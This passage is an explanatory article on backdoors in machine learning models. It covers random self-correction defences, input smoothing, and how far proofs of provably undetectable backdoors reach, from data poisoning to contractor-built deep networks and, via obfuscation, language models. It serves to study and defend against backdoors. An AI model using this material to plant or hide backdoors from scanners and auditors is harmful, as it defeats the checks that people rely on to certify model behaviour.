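Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 38. The program computes 7 + 38 = 45 and 5 − 38 = −33, which counts as 67 because the numbers wrap around at 100. It then adds 45 and 67 to get 112, which becomes 12. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error unlikely. A planted wrong answer for 7 + 5 has almost no effect, because the user rarely asks for that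 sum directly.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a quantity by a linear formula. Suppose a pump's power should be twice its flow plus 1, but an attacker has made the model predict 100 when the flow is 4. The defender queries the model at flows of 1 and 3, gets 3 and 7, and extends the line through these points to get 9 at a flow of 4. Because a pair may include another corrupted answer, the defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. With many input variables, the defender chooses two points on a line through the input of interest so that each point is uniformly random on its own. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables.

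Errors grow, however. If the model outputs 7.1 instead of 7 at a flow of 3, the prediction at 4 becomes 9.15, so an error of 0.1 grows to 0.15. With n variables, the basic theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs to keep the final error below δ. For 100 variables, that limit is δ/2,000. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth in a second version, which assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless.

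They prove results for three kinds of task:

- **Linear functions.** The method corrects one answer at a time, as in the pump example.
- **Polynomials.** It again corrects one answer at a time, but errors grow much faster with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These are combinations of simple yes-or-no patterns, each with a substantial weight, and they include shallow decision trees. The defender uses the suspect model to find the patterns, then estimates their weights from clean data and builds a whole new model.

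In every case, the assumption is about the true answers, not the suspect model. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample, but the attacker can otherwise design the model however they like. The attacker can even choose which input to corrupt, whereas the trigger in Christiano and colleagues' game is random. But some assumption about the task is unavoidable, and nobody has a formula for determining from pixels whether an image shows a stop sign. The method must also require fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch, or the defender might as well do that.

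Averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input is a more widely applicable defence. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that this blocks an attacker's changes up to a chosen size, if the true answer varies smoothly. An attacker who knows that size can make a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a malicious trainer can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a given one, so that averaging returns the corrupted answer. Their method avoids this by querying the model at points spread across the whole range of inputs.

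### How far the proofs apply to real backdoors

The impossibility proofs concern the best attacker their assumptions allow, whereas TrojAI's evaluators planted backdoors by more ordinary methods. A scanner can therefore do well in the contests even though it provably cannot detect some backdoors. The dispute is over how close a real attacker could come to planting a provably undetectable one.

Data poisoning probably falls well short of formal undetectability. The proofs about weights require an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training, and someone who adds pictures to a dataset doesn't control them. According to the 2022 paper, the success of spectral defences suggests that data poisoning is unlikely to meet the formal standard. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title.

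A dishonest contractor is more of a concern, and several recent papers try to extend the results to the networks that contractors supply. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the 2022 results about weights apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which gives a clear standard for what honest weights look like. The 2026 paper addresses pretrained image classifiers with several layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also covers modern networks, but calls its backdoors only "conjecturally" undetectable. It claims that every trained network contains directions in its activations that an attacker could exploit, so the attacker would only have to find one. If so, honest networks would have the weakness too, and a scanner would face the same difficulty as with natural Trojans.

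*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that backdoors in certain deep networks can be hard to detect even for a tester with unlimited computing power. The proof requires a first layer that compresses its input with fixed random weights, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a distance of 0.1, and a tester would then identify the backdoored network at most 55% of the time.

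This backdoor lets the attacker find two very different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output, rather than reverse a decision with a small change to the input. Such a pair could produce a false match in a system that compares pictures. Networks of this kind without a backdoor also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently without the secret. A scan of the weights would find almost no sign of the backdoor, because networks with and without it differ mainly in what their makers know.

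Bogdanov and colleagues also criticise the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The key therefore gives its owner no special power, which makes the backdoor less valuable to an attacker, though the proof of undetectability still holds. They also report that Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to extend undetectable backdoors to a class of neural networks and language models. These constructions are far from practical, and even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits.

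Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the random Fourier features backdoor using only standard numerical software, as described in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their statistical tests found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models. This agrees with the theory but adds little support for undetectability, because a better test might find one. The guarantee still depends on the assumption that the lattice problems are hard.

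How the input reaches the model also limits these attacks, because the secret change has to arrive mostly intact. This is easy in a loan application that the attacker types in. A road sign, however, reaches the classifier through a camera, with changing light, distance and angle, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel values would probably not survive. A plain yellow sticker does survive, but a trigger that works under so many conditions is also easier for a scanner to find.

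The proofs mean that the car maker can't rely on a clean scan alone to certify a network from a contractor it doesn't trust, however good the scanner. It also needs evidence about how the contractor made the network. Reese and colleagues recommend combining checks on where models and data come from with filtering and monitoring while the system runs.
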